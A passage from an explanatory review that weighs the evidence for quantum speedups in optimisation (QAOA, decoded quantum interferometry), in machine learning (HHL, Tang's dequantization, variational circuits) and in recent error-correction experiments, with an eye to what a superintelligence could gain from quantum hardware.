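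Ruslan Shaydulin and colleagues simulated the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) without noise on strings of up to 40 symbols. With 12 layers, its running time grew like $1.46^N$ for strings of length $N$, which is worse than the $1.34^N$ of the best classical heuristic. Combining QAOA with a form of Grover's search would reduce this to about $1.21^N$, the best scaling anyone has measured on the problem. That is roughly the classical time to the power of 2/3, which is less than a quadratic speedup, and slow error-corrected gates could easily cancel that speedup at practical sizes. The figures are fits to small cases and might change for longer strings.

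The hardware is far from testing this. Quantinuum and JPMorgan Chase ran QAOA on trapped-ion machines, using circuits built entirely from fault-tolerant components (Perlin, He and colleagues, *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, *Physical Review X*, November 2026). For strings of five and six symbols, adding a second layer or making the circuit more precise raised the chance of finding the best string, even though it also gave the circuit more chances to fail. The protected circuits did about as well as unprotected ones for strings of up to eight symbols, but worse at nine.

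The largest run used 97 physical qubits to choose a portfolio from 12 assets. It beat random guessing, but two circuit layers did worse than one because of the extra errors. The team had picked a problem whose circuit needed few T gates, and a laptop can check all 4,096 possible portfolios in an instant. The experiment is an advance in error correction but gives no evidence of a speedup.

### Decoded quantum interferometry

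Annealing and QAOA both work directly with the energies of candidate answers. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced an algorithm, DQI, that instead uses a Fourier transform, as Shor's algorithm does. DQI has the strongest evidence of a very large speedup of any quantum optimisation algorithm.

In the exam example, the computer starts with a superposition of five records. One is blank and each of the others names one of the four pairs that should be kept apart. It then does the following:

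1. It flips the sign of the records that name a pair, because each pair should be in different sessions.
2. In a second set of qubits, it writes down which exams are in the recorded pair.
3. It uses that list to work out the pair again, and erases the original record so that the amplitudes can interfere.
4. It applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit in the second set and measures them. The result is a timetable.

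With the right starting amplitudes, each timetable gets an amplitude proportional to $2 - E$, which is 6 for a timetable with no clashes, 2 for one with two clashes and −2 for one with four. The chance of measuring a timetable with no clashes is 56%. On average, three of the four pairs avoid a clash, the same as with one layer of QAOA.

Recording several pairs at once would favour good timetables more strongly, but step 3 then becomes harder. The pairs AB and CD contain the same four exams as BC and DA, so the computer couldn't tell which record to erase. In general, it has to work out which constraints went into a sum. Engineers face the same problem when they decode a message with errors, and they have spent decades designing fast decoders for certain codes. If a decoder can handle $\ell$ of the $m$ constraints at once, and a random answer satisfies half of them, then on large problems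 DQI satisfies an average fraction of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{m}\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{m}\right)}$$

for $\ell$ up to half of $m$.

The best case for DQI is a curve-fitting problem called optimal polynomial intersection. All arithmetic uses remainders on division by a prime $p$. Each of $p - 1$ points has a list of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial with $n$ coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The matching code is a Reed–Solomon code, the kind used in CDs and QR codes, which has an excellent decoder. If about half of all values are allowed at each point and $n$ is a tenth of $p$, the decoder can correct errors at up to 5% of the points, and DQI finds a polynomial that takes an allowed value at 71.8% of them.

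The best known fast classical method, Prange's algorithm, fits the polynomial exactly through allowed values at $n$ points and leaves the rest to chance. If $n$ is a tenth of the points and half the values are allowed at each, it satisfies about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$ of the constraints. As far as anyone knows, doing much better classically takes exponential time. For $p = 521$ and about 260 coefficients, there are about $10^{706}$ possible polynomials. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* cites an estimate that 5.7 million Toffoli gates could solve a case beyond classical reach. At the 27.5 microseconds per gate assumed earlier, they would take under three minutes.

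DQI has done less well on problems without algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues designed a set of 50,000 sparse equations on which DQI beat all the general-purpose classical methods they tried. They then wrote a classical program tailored to those equations, which beat DQI's result in seven minutes.

| Problem | Satisfied by DQI | Satisfied by the best classical method compared |
|---|---|---|
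| Polynomial fitting, $n = p/10$ | 71.8% | 55% |
| Polynomial fitting, $n = p/2$ | 93.3% | 75% |
| 50,000 sparse equations | 83.1% | 88.0% |

Ojas Parekh proved in *No Quantum Advantage in Decoded Quantum Interferometry for MaxCut* (2025) that wherever DQI gives a useful guarantee on large Max-Cut problems, a classical computer can solve them exactly in polynomial time. The obstacle, as in the exam example, is that two sets of links become indistinguishable as soon as they form a closed loop together, and most networks that are hard to cut contain many short loops. *Cycle Codes and Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) reports that nobody has yet achieved an advantage on sparse problems of this general kind.

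For polynomial fitting, the advantage looks stronger than it did in 2024. Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues studied a version in which a black box holds random lists of allowed values (*A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*, 2026). In one example, DQI satisfies about 85.7% of the constraints, while any classical algorithm provably needs superpolynomially many queries to do noticeably better than 65%. The proof adapts Yamakawa and Zhandry's argument about the word puzzle. It does not cover the original problem, where a classical computer can read the lists and look for a pattern. Kramer and colleagues also cite experiments in which a classical sampling method matched DQI on problems of substantial size, though its running time appeared to grow exponentially.

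Polynomial fitting has links to cryptography and error-correcting codes, but nobody has found an industrial scheduling or routing problem with the structure DQI needs.

### What the Unique Games theorem rules out

The classical guarantee of 88% for Max-Cut comes from an algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson. It gives each point of the network an arrow in a space of many dimensions and spreads the arrows of linked points as far apart as possible. A classical computer can do this quickly with a method called semidefinite programming. The algorithm then cuts the space in two at random and groups the points by which side their arrows fall on. On average, the result has at least 0.878 times as many links between the groups as the best cut.

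For decades nobody knew whether a guarantee better than 0.878 was possible. Johan Håstad had proved that guaranteeing more than about 0.941 is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for doing so could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. A quantum computer might still have achieved a guarantee between 0.878 and 0.941 without having to solve NP-complete problems.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 closed that range. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables and the value of either one fixes the value of the other. OpenAI proved that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Earlier researchers had shown that this would make 0.878 the limit for Max-Cut, and that similar limits would apply to every problem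 of satisfying as many small constraints as possible. Aaronson reports that OpenAI also released proofs for these problems that do not depend on the conjecture.

Any polynomial-time quantum algorithm that guaranteed even 0.88 on every network would therefore solve all NP-complete problems. The limit is even stricter for the general class of problems DQI addresses. Kramer, Schubert and Eisert (2026) proved in *Tight inapproximability of max-LINSAT and implications for decoded quantum interferometry* that beating a random guess by any fixed fraction on these problems is NP-hard. This doesn't conflict with DQI's success on polynomial fitting, because the hard cases lack the algebraic structure that DQI uses.

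### The room that remains

These theorems apply to guarantees that hold for every input, and few comparable results exist for typical inputs. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need a method that works on every possible map. Quantum computers could therefore have an advantage on particular families of problems, though classical programs also do much better on ordinary cases than on the worst ones. For one family of random magnet problems, Andrea Montanari found a fast classical algorithm that, under a widely believed assumption, gets as close to the best answer as desired, so a quantum computer could improve those answers only slightly.

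Quantum computers probably have a very large advantage on at least one family of optimisation problems. Niklas Pirnay and colleagues encoded RSA keys as optimisation problems, so that a quantum computer can find good answers by running Shor's algorithm. A classical computer can't find equally good ones in polynomial time unless it can break RSA. These problems wouldn't come up in industry, but they show that the Unique Games theorem doesn't rule out large gains on special inputs.

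A convincing test on a practical problem would count the whole running time, including loading the problem and reading the answer. It would fix the problems and the required quality of the answers in advance, and cover a wide enough range of problem sizes to show how the running time grows. It would compare the quantum computer with modern classical processors running programs tailored to the problem, since such programs have overturned several earlier claims. Answers to optimisation problems are easier to check than the results of the sampling experiments, because anyone can measure an answer's quality by calculating its energy.

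Polynomial fitting with a few hundred points would be a good first test once machines can run millions of reliable gates. If decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) satisfied 93% of the constraints and classical programmers couldn't come close in a public challenge, that would be strong evidence of a quantum advantage in optimisation. A superintelligence would be much harder to beat than those programmers, because it could write a tailored classical solver for each new family of problems. It could also look for the structure DQI needs in real schedules and routes, where people have so far found none.

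## Whether quantum computers would speed up machine learning

Training a neural network is an optimisation problem in which a computer adjusts the network's billions of weights to reduce its errors. If a quantum computer could do this much faster, or run the finished network faster, it would improve an AI's learning and thinking in general, not just its performance on a few special problems. The view that quantum computing would bring broad gains depends on this possibility more than on anything else. Much of the hope for such speedups began with an algorithm for solving equations.

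### The linear-systems algorithm

Many machine learning methods work by solving linear equations. To predict house prices from size and age, for example, a computer finds the weights that best fit past sales, and those weights solve a set of linear equations. In general, the task is to find $x$ in $Ax = b$, where $b$ is a list of $N$ known numbers, $x$ is a list of $N$ unknowns and $A$ is a table of coefficients.

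Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, showed how to do this with a number of steps that grows only like a power of $\log N$. Their algorithm, known as HHL, stores $b$ in the amplitudes of a few qubits, so 40 qubits can hold a trillion numbers. A case with two unknowns shows how it works:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2 = 1, \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}x_2 = 0$$

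The table of coefficients leaves the list $(1, 1)$ unchanged and halves the list $(1, -1)$. The algorithm uses these two scaling factors, 1 and ½, as follows:

1. It encodes $b = (1, 0)$ in the amplitudes of a qubit. This list is half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$.
2. Phase estimation, the procedure that finds a molecule's energy, writes the scaling factor of each part into extra qubits.
3. The computer rotates one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is proportional to one divided by the scaling factor. This gives the second part twice the weight of the first.
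4. It erases the record of the factors and measures the last qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining amplitudes are in proportion to the solution, $(1.5, -0.5)$. If not, it starts again.

HHL's running time grows roughly like $s^2\kappa^2\log(N)/\epsilon$, where $s$ is the largest number of nonzero coefficients in any equation, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, and $\kappa$, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest scaling factor to the smallest. A standard classical method takes about $Ns\sqrt{\kappa}\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps on suitable equations. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a system of linear equations of the kind HHL solves, so a classical method as fast as HHL could efficiently simulate any quantum computer.

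### The conditions on the gain

HHL is fast only if the computer can prepare $b$ quickly. This may be easy if a simple formula generates its entries. Real data, such as a trillion measurements, have no such formula, so the computer has to handle each number at least once. It also needs to prepare $b$ about $\kappa$ times, because step 4 often fails and each round of amplitude amplification repeats the preparation.

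Suppose $N$ is a trillion, $\kappa$ is 10 and the permitted error is 1%. Suppose also that each classical step takes a nanosecond and each quantum step takes 27.5 microseconds, the gate time used earlier. The table leaves out constant factors and $s$.

| Method | Steps | Time, one step after another |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ | 4 hours |
| HHL without loading | 400,000 | 11 seconds |
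| HHL, loading $b$ ten times | $10^{13}$ | 9 years |

Loading the data cancels almost all the savings in steps, and because quantum gates are slow, the quantum computer takes much longer overall than a classical one. The coefficients in $A$ cause the same problem unless a short rule generates them.

The proposed remedy is to store the data in QRAM, the quantum memory mentioned earlier. Filling it still takes $N$ steps, but many calculations could then use the data without repeating those steps. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM working could often solve the original problem themselves.

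The equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that $\kappa$ is small. With a trillion unknowns and a $\kappa$ of a million, the factor of $\kappa^2$ in the running time is also a trillion, and the advantage disappears. A better algorithm can't remove this obstacle entirely. Harrow and colleagues showed that if the running time grew substantially more slowly than $\kappa$, quantum computers could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes.

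Finally, the answer is a quantum state, and measuring it gives only one position in the list. Reading all $N$ unknowns takes at least $N$ runs, so HHL is useful only for getting a summary. In *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010), Andris Ambainis gives an example in which every unknown is either 1 or −1 and the computer can estimate what fraction of them are −1.

### Tang's classical algorithm

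For a while, recommending products seemed to meet all these conditions. A shop's records form a table of $m$ customers and $n$ products, and a small number $k$ of typical tastes explains most of it. The shop needs only one good suggestion, not the completed table. *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) gave a quantum algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in $k$ and in the logarithm of the table's size, while the known classical methods took time polynomial in $m$ and $n$. *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (Preskill, 2018) called this a significant speedup for a real application, but noted that nobody had a convincing argument that classical computers couldn't match it.

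Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match a quantum algorithm for recommending products to a shop's customers, but instead found one that came close. The quantum algorithm assumes that the shop keeps its records in a special data structure, and *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) shows that a classical computer can use that structure too.

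Suppose a customer's ratings of four products are 1, 3, 1 and 5. The structure stores their squares (1, 9, 1 and 25), the sum of each pair (10 and 26) and the total, 36. A quantum computer uses these sums to prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the ratings. A classical computer can use them to pick a product at random. It chooses the second pair with probability 26/36, then the last product with probability 25/26, or 25/36 overall. Measuring the quantum state would give the last product with the same probability.

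Tang's algorithm uses such random picks to select a small sample of the table that reflects the main tastes. It then draws a recommendation with nearly the same probabilities as the quantum algorithm. The sample's size depends on $k$ and the required accuracy, not on the number of customers or products. The quantum advantage therefore fell from exponential to polynomial. The remaining polynomial was large, since Tang's original bound grows roughly like $k^{12}$, which is a trillion for ten typical tastes, before other factors are included.

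### How far dequantization reaches

*Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Chia, Gilyén and colleagues, 2019) extended Tang's idea to most quantum machine learning that relies on data with a few dominant patterns, including methods for clustering, classification and regression. More recently, *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) gave a classical algorithm for another candidate for a quantum speedup, learning with optimised random features.

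This framework does not cover HHL on sparse equations, where most coefficients are zero, or data that comes from a quantum system, so quantum computers could still have an advantage there. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) tested the new classical algorithms and found that they worked well only on very large, well-conditioned tables with few dominant patterns. Real data sets are often sparse and have many such patterns.

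Even where dequantization works, it doesn't remove the whole quantum advantage. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) used $\rho^2$ to measure the effective number of patterns in a table. For well-conditioned equations, a quantum computer with QRAM needs about $\rho$ queries, while the best classical algorithms need about $\rho^4$. They proved that no classical algorithm can do much better in the worst case, and GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the central part of that result. With 10,000 patterns, $\rho$ is 100, so the quantum computer needs roughly 100 queries and the classical algorithms roughly 100 million. This is a much larger gain than Grover's algorithm offers, but the count leaves out the resources needed to build the QRAM.

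### Quantum circuits that learn

Another approach replaces the neural network with a variational quantum circuit, whose gates have adjustable angles. The quantum computer runs the circuit and measures a score, and a classical computer changes the angles to improve the score, much as it would adjust a network's weights. QAOA uses this kind of circuit.

The main obstacle is the barren plateau, a region where the score changes too little to show which way to adjust the angles. Suppose a circuit rotates each of 50 qubits by its own angle, and the score is the chance that all of them read 0. With random angles, each qubit reads 0 half the time on average, so the average score is about $10^{-15}$. Detecting a score that small takes around $10^{15}$ runs, or 36 years at a million runs a second, and training the circuit requires many such measurements.

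Scoring the average number of 0s instead solves the problem, because changing any angle then has a visible effect. But a classical computer can calculate this score one qubit at a time. (In this toy circuit it could calculate the first score too, because the qubits never interact.)

Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, found a similar trade-off in commonly used designs. The score measures the overlap between two objects in a space that grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and such overlaps are usually tiny. Circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus tend to confine the calculation to a small part of this space. A classical computer can simulate that part, sometimes using initial measurements from a quantum computer.

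This is strong evidence about existing designs, but it isn't a theorem about all circuits. Cerezo and colleagues constructed an exception, though they call it highly contrived. A good choice of starting angles might also avoid the flat regions. According to *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Huang and colleagues have since run models on 68 qubits that are easy to train and hard to simulate. A classical computer can train these models efficiently, but using them takes a quantum computer. Their work shows that the trade-off isn't universal, but not that such models are better at any task people care about. On ordinary tasks, *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) finds that quantum models are sometimes competitive with classical ones, but the result depends heavily on the data and on the classical model chosen for comparison.

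### Learning from quantum experiments

Loading is not a problem when the data are already quantum states. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments than a classical computer that receives only measurement results.

The advantage comes from storing several copies of a quantum state and measuring them together. Some properties of a qubit can't be measured at the same time, because measuring one disturbs the other. But with two copies of the qubit, a quantum computer can measure the product of the copies' values for each property in the same run. With many qubits, a joint measurement gives information about exponentially many properties at once. An experiment with 40 superconducting qubits demonstrated a substantial advantage.

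A superintelligence could use this advantage to study new materials or read quantum sensors, if it could transfer their quantum states into a quantum computer intact. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) doubts that the advantage will carry over to classical tasks such as generating language, and suggests it may be limited to subjects like physics and chemistry.

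### Learning from classical data

Quantum computers also have advantages on specially built classical tasks. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme designed a set of numbers whose labels depend on their discrete logarithms. A quantum computer can learn to label new numbers correctly, while a classical one can hardly beat guessing unless it can calculate discrete logarithms efficiently. The advantage comes essentially from Shor's algorithm, so it is weak evidence that quantum computers would learn better from photographs or text.

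Zhao and colleagues proved a much broader result in April 2026. A small quantum computer can classify data, find its main patterns and solve linear equations with exponentially less memory than any classical computer that uses the same number of samples. The proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about complexity classes.

The method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids storing the data. Suppose there are $N$ possible items, each labelled "yes" or "no", and the algorithm needs to flip the sign of every "yes" item's amplitude. The computer receives $M$ random samples, one at a time. For each "yes", it turns that item's amplitude by a small angle, $\pi N/M$, and then discards the sample. Each item comes up about $M/N$ times, so the turns for a "yes" item add up to about half a circle, which flips the sign. An algorithm that makes $Q$ queries with a total error of $\epsilon$ needs about $NQ^2/\epsilon$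 samples.

Zhao and colleagues ran classical simulations based on film reviews and gene activity in single cells, and estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace a memory 10,000 to a million times larger. The method saves memory but not time. Finding one item among a trillion takes around 40 Toffoli gates, so at 27.5 microseconds per gate, processing a trillion samples one after another would take about 35 years. A classical processor reading a billion samples a second would process them in 17 minutes. Zhao and colleagues accept that classical computers with enough memory may be faster, though they hope to run many of the quantum operations in parallel.

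Memory for raw data is also cheap. A training set of ten trillion tokens takes about 40 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on a few hard drives. Saving memory would matter more for data that arrive too fast to store, as in particle colliders. If the data also keep changing while the underlying pattern stays the same, a classical computer with too little memory needs superpolynomially more samples.

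Current hardware can't exploit this. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, compiled a version for comparing eight short DNA sequences. The main part of the circuit needed about 398,000 two-qubit gates for only 1,024 samples, even after repeated operations were merged. Compiling the samples in advance also removed the guaranteed memory advantage.

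### What a large neural network needs

Large networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for the same money, a quantum computer is about $10^{13}$ times slower than classical chips. Slower gates account for a factor of 1,000, error correction for 100, and the classical chips' parallel operations for 100 million. The table shows how large a task must be, given this estimate, for the quantum algorithm to be faster. It ignores constant factors and assumes free QRAM where the algorithm needs it.

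| Task | Quantum steps | Classical steps | Break-even size | Typical size now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices | $N^2$ | $N^3$ | $10^{13}$ | about 16,000 |
| Comparing all pairs of $N$ tokens in a text | $N^{1.5}$ | $N^2$ | $10^{26}$ | up to about a million |
| Trying $N$ training set-ups | $\sqrt{N}$ | $N$ | $10^{26}$ | hundreds |

The middle row also assumes that each token is strongly related to only a few others. Running a trained network offers little more room for a quantum speedup. One proposed algorithm takes time proportional to the number of neurons instead of the number of connections, so a network with about 16,000 connections per neuron would run at most about 16,000 times faster.

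A more ambitious proposal by Junyu Liu and colleagues treats a whole series of training steps as one enormous set of linear equations and solves it with a version of HHL. In theory, the solving time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, estimated when this would beat a classical computer over 100 training steps:

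| What the comparison includes | Weights at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations only | about 1,000 | about 30 years |
| Also loading the data and reading the answer | about a million | about 300 billion years |
| The full process, against ordinary training | about $10^{21}$ | over 3 trillion years |

Reading out 100 weights to the required accuracy takes about ten billion runs. To set up the equations, a classical computer must also calculate the network's gradient, the direction in which each weight should change. Ordinary training calculates the gradient once per step, so the quantum method can save at most a factor of about 100, however large the network is.

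For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 has about $7 \times 10^{11}$ weights, and its training took 2.8 million processor-hours. Wolf and colleagues based their estimate on a slower equation solver than the one Liu's team intended, so a faster solver would improve the figures. But they assumed 10-nanosecond quantum gates and a classical computer about a million times slower than one modern AI chip. Both assumptions favour the quantum computer.

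### What would change the picture

The need to load data doesn't by itself rule out a large gain in training. A network with a trillion weights that learns from ten trillion tokens needs about $10^{25}$ multiplications, while handling each token and each weight once takes only about $10^{13}$ steps. An ideal quantum algorithm could therefore save a factor of up to about $10^{12}$. That is still slightly less than the $10^{13}$ slowdown of present quantum hardware at equal cost, so the hardware would have to improve too. No known algorithm comes close to that saving for the dense networks in use today.

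Cheap, reliable quantum random-access memory (QRAM) would be the most important hardware advance. With a fourth-power speedup like the one Chakrabarti and colleagues studied, a quantum computer would break even on problems that take it about 20,000 queries and a classical computer $2 \times 10^{17}$, if each look-up were as fast as the slowdown figure assumes. Problems of that size are realistic. An AI developer would still need to find a valuable task with the right kind of data, because the fourth-power speedup holds only in the worst case.

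The most convincing evidence would be a quantum computer that trained a useful model on ordinary data for less money than the best classical system, including the cost of loading the data and reading out the model. A superintelligence might find a way to do this, or design a kind of AI that suits quantum hardware better than neural networks do.

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly. Sevilla and Moreno raise the possibility that quantum simulations of materials would lead to better classical chips. Those chips would run every program faster, including neural networks, without the need to load data into a quantum computer.

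## Whether and when large reliable quantum computers will exist

Most of the algorithms described so far need millions or billions of gates to work in a row, but on today's best hardware a gate between two qubits fails about once in a thousand uses. Error correction can, in theory, lower the error rate enough to run these algorithms. A superintelligence would gain little from a quantum computer until error correction worked on hundreds or thousands of logical qubits at once.

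### From three bits to the surface code

The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If one copy flips, a majority vote restores it. The code fails only when at least two copies flip. If each copy flips with probability $p$, the chance of failure is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $p = 1\%$ that is about 0.03%, some 34 times lower than the error rate of a single bit. If $p$ is above one half, the code makes errors more likely.

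A quantum computer can't copy an unknown state, and measuring the qubits to take a vote would destroy their superposition. Instead, it can spread one qubit with amplitudes $a$ and $b$ over three, so that 000 has amplitude $a$ and 111 has amplitude $b$. Extra qubits then measure only whether neighbours match:

| Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | None |
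| Differ | Match | Qubit 1 flipped |
| Differ | Differ | Qubit 2 flipped |
| Match | Differ | Qubit 3 flipped |

The states 000 and 111 give the same results, so the checks reveal nothing about $a$ and $b$.

Qubits also undergo phase flips, which reverse the sign of the amplitude for 1. The three-qubit code can't detect these, so a full quantum code needs a second kind of check. Together, the two kinds of check also handle slight errors. If a stray field rotates a qubit a little, its state is mostly correct with a small amplitude for having flipped, and the checks force it to be either correct or fully flipped.

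The surface code puts $d \times d$ data qubits on a flat grid, where $d$ is the code distance, with $d^2 - 1$ measuring qubits between them. Each measuring qubit checks the two or four data qubits next to it. Half of the measuring qubits check for bit flips and half for phase flips. The computer repeats the checks in cycles, and a classical program called a decoder works out which errors probably caused the results. Only a chain of at least $d$ errors, running from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge, can change the logical qubit without setting off a check. The decoder can correct any set of up to $(d-1)/2$ errors. A grid of distance 3 uses 17 physical qubits, and one of distance 7 uses 97.

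### The threshold theorem

A larger error-correcting code has more components that can fail. Researchers invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved a year later that it can still reduce the overall error rate, as *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) recounts. According to the threshold theorem, a quantum computer can run a computation of any length with any desired reliability if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold. Above the threshold, adding qubits makes the result less reliable. The usual proofs assume that errors in different places are mostly independent.

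For the surface code, the logical error rate per cycle is roughly

$$\varepsilon_d \approx A\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

where $p$ is the physical error rate, $p_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold and $A$ is a constant of about 0.1. The ratio $\Lambda = p_{\text{th}}/p$ is the factor by which the error rate falls each time $d$ goes up by 2. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between 0.5% and 1.14% per gate, depending on the assumptions.

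Gidney's design for breaking RSA keeps about 1,400 logical qubits running for 12 hours at a million cycles a second. That creates about $6 \times 10^{13}$ chances for an error, so each logical qubit needs an error rate of around $10^{-14}$ per cycle. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.1%, the formula for the logical error rate becomes $0.1 \times 10^{-(d+1)/2}$, which reaches $10^{-14}$ at $d = 25$. A patch of that size takes $2 \times 25^2 - 1 = 1{,}249$ physical qubits. Gidney allows 1,352, which leaves a gap between neighbouring patches.

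| Physical error rate | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 87 | 15,137 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 1,249 |
| 0.01% | 13 | 337 |

Getting just below the threshold is therefore not enough for a practical machine.

### Storing a logical qubit

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) was the first paper to show clearly that a larger surface code can outperform a smaller one by the kind of margin theory predicts. On the superconducting chip Willow, a distance-7 logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, compared with 119 for the best of its physical qubits. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues, 2025) then demonstrated below-threshold performance with neutral atoms, though only over four rounds of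 correction.

Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine Helios holds the record for quantum error correction. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 0.055%, 0.0038% and 0.0005% per cycle at distances 3, 5 and 7. The experiment used the colour code, a relative of the surface code that makes some logical gates easier. Hughes (2026) described the result for a wider audience in November in *A new record in quantum error correction*.

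| Experiment | Hardware | Qubits in the machine | Largest code | Error per cycle | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Quantum AI | Superconducting | 105 | Surface, distance 7 | 0.143% | 2.14 |
| Bluvstein and colleagues | Neutral atoms | 448 | Surface, distance 5 | 0.62% | 2.14 |
| Lavasani and colleagues | Trapped ions | 98 | Colour, distance 7 | 0.0005% | 12 |

The Helios figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. But the trend across the three distances is clear, and $\Lambda = 12$ is much better than anyone had shown before.

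### Computing with logical qubits

All the results in the table are for memory, where the machine stores a logical qubit and later checks whether it has survived. Computing also needs gates on logical qubits, and some are much harder to protect than others. Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate and the controlled-NOT (CNOT) gate that links two qubits, are comparatively easy to protect. But a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer also needs T gates or Toffoli gates, which use up magic states.

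Lavasani and colleagues used Helios to run random Clifford operations on pairs of distance-5 logical qubits, with an error rate of 0.007% per operation. Helios had too few qubits to do the same at distance 7.

Superconducting chips are at an earlier stage. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the 107-qubit Chinese processor Zuchongzhi 3.2 to merge, split and reshape patches of surface code, and built logical gates from these steps. *Science* published the work on 4 December 2026, according to *我国学者在量子纠错领域取得关键突破* (Zhou and Wang, 2026). At distance 3, the CNOT gate had a fidelity of 64% and the Hadamard gate 85%. These fidelities are too low for any useful computation, and the team did not attempt T gates. The advance was running a full set of Clifford gates under repeated error correction without discarding any runs.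 *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from another Chinese group, had already described related operations in June.

Neutral atoms have come closest to showing every ingredient in one machine. Bluvstein and colleagues performed logical T gates with small three-dimensional codes, and reused atoms during a computation instead of reloading them. The review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that in July 2025 researchers purified magic states on logical qubits made of atoms. These experiments tested the methods, but they used small codes and did not reach error rates low enough for long computations.

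### The run on 70 logical qubits

In early December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described a run that no supercomputer could check, on 70 "error corrected" logical qubits, but the scientific papers support a much weaker claim.

IBM and the University of Chicago had announced the run in July. The experiment detected errors but did not correct them. In the three-qubit code, for example, detection means discarding the run whenever two neighbouring qubits differ, while correction means working out which qubit flipped and carrying on. Detection can make small experiments much more accurate, but it requires discarding most of the runs.

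Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, report a revised version with 64 logical qubits on 76 physical ones. Twelve of the physical qubits served as checks, so no logical qubit was protected by a block of dozens of physical qubits. The team kept only the runs that passed the checks, about one in 2,600, and certified a fidelity of at least 0.349 for them. If a circuit ten times as large had ten times as many chances to set off a check, about one run in $10^{34}$ would pass. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone can't scale indefinitely.

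Classical computers have also caught up with the task of producing random samples from a circuit. The first version arranged its 70 qubits in a line, and researchers soon calculated the probabilities of its samples. IBM's team then moved to 64 qubits in a ring. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, produced the same number of samples from the ring on eight graphics processors, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. This took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer.

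The error checks helped make the task easy for a classical computer. The team could add T gates only where the checks would not register them as errors, and most such places were late in the circuit, where T gates add little to the work of a classical simulation. Only one of the 314 T gates came in the first 50 of the 73 layers.

### Denser codes and movable atoms

The surface code uses a separate patch of physical qubits for each logical qubit. Denser codes let several logical qubits share the same physical ones. *Certified decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2026) describes IBM's "gross" code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits and 144 measuring qubits. That is 24 physical qubits for each logical one, about a tenth of what the surface code would need for the same protection.

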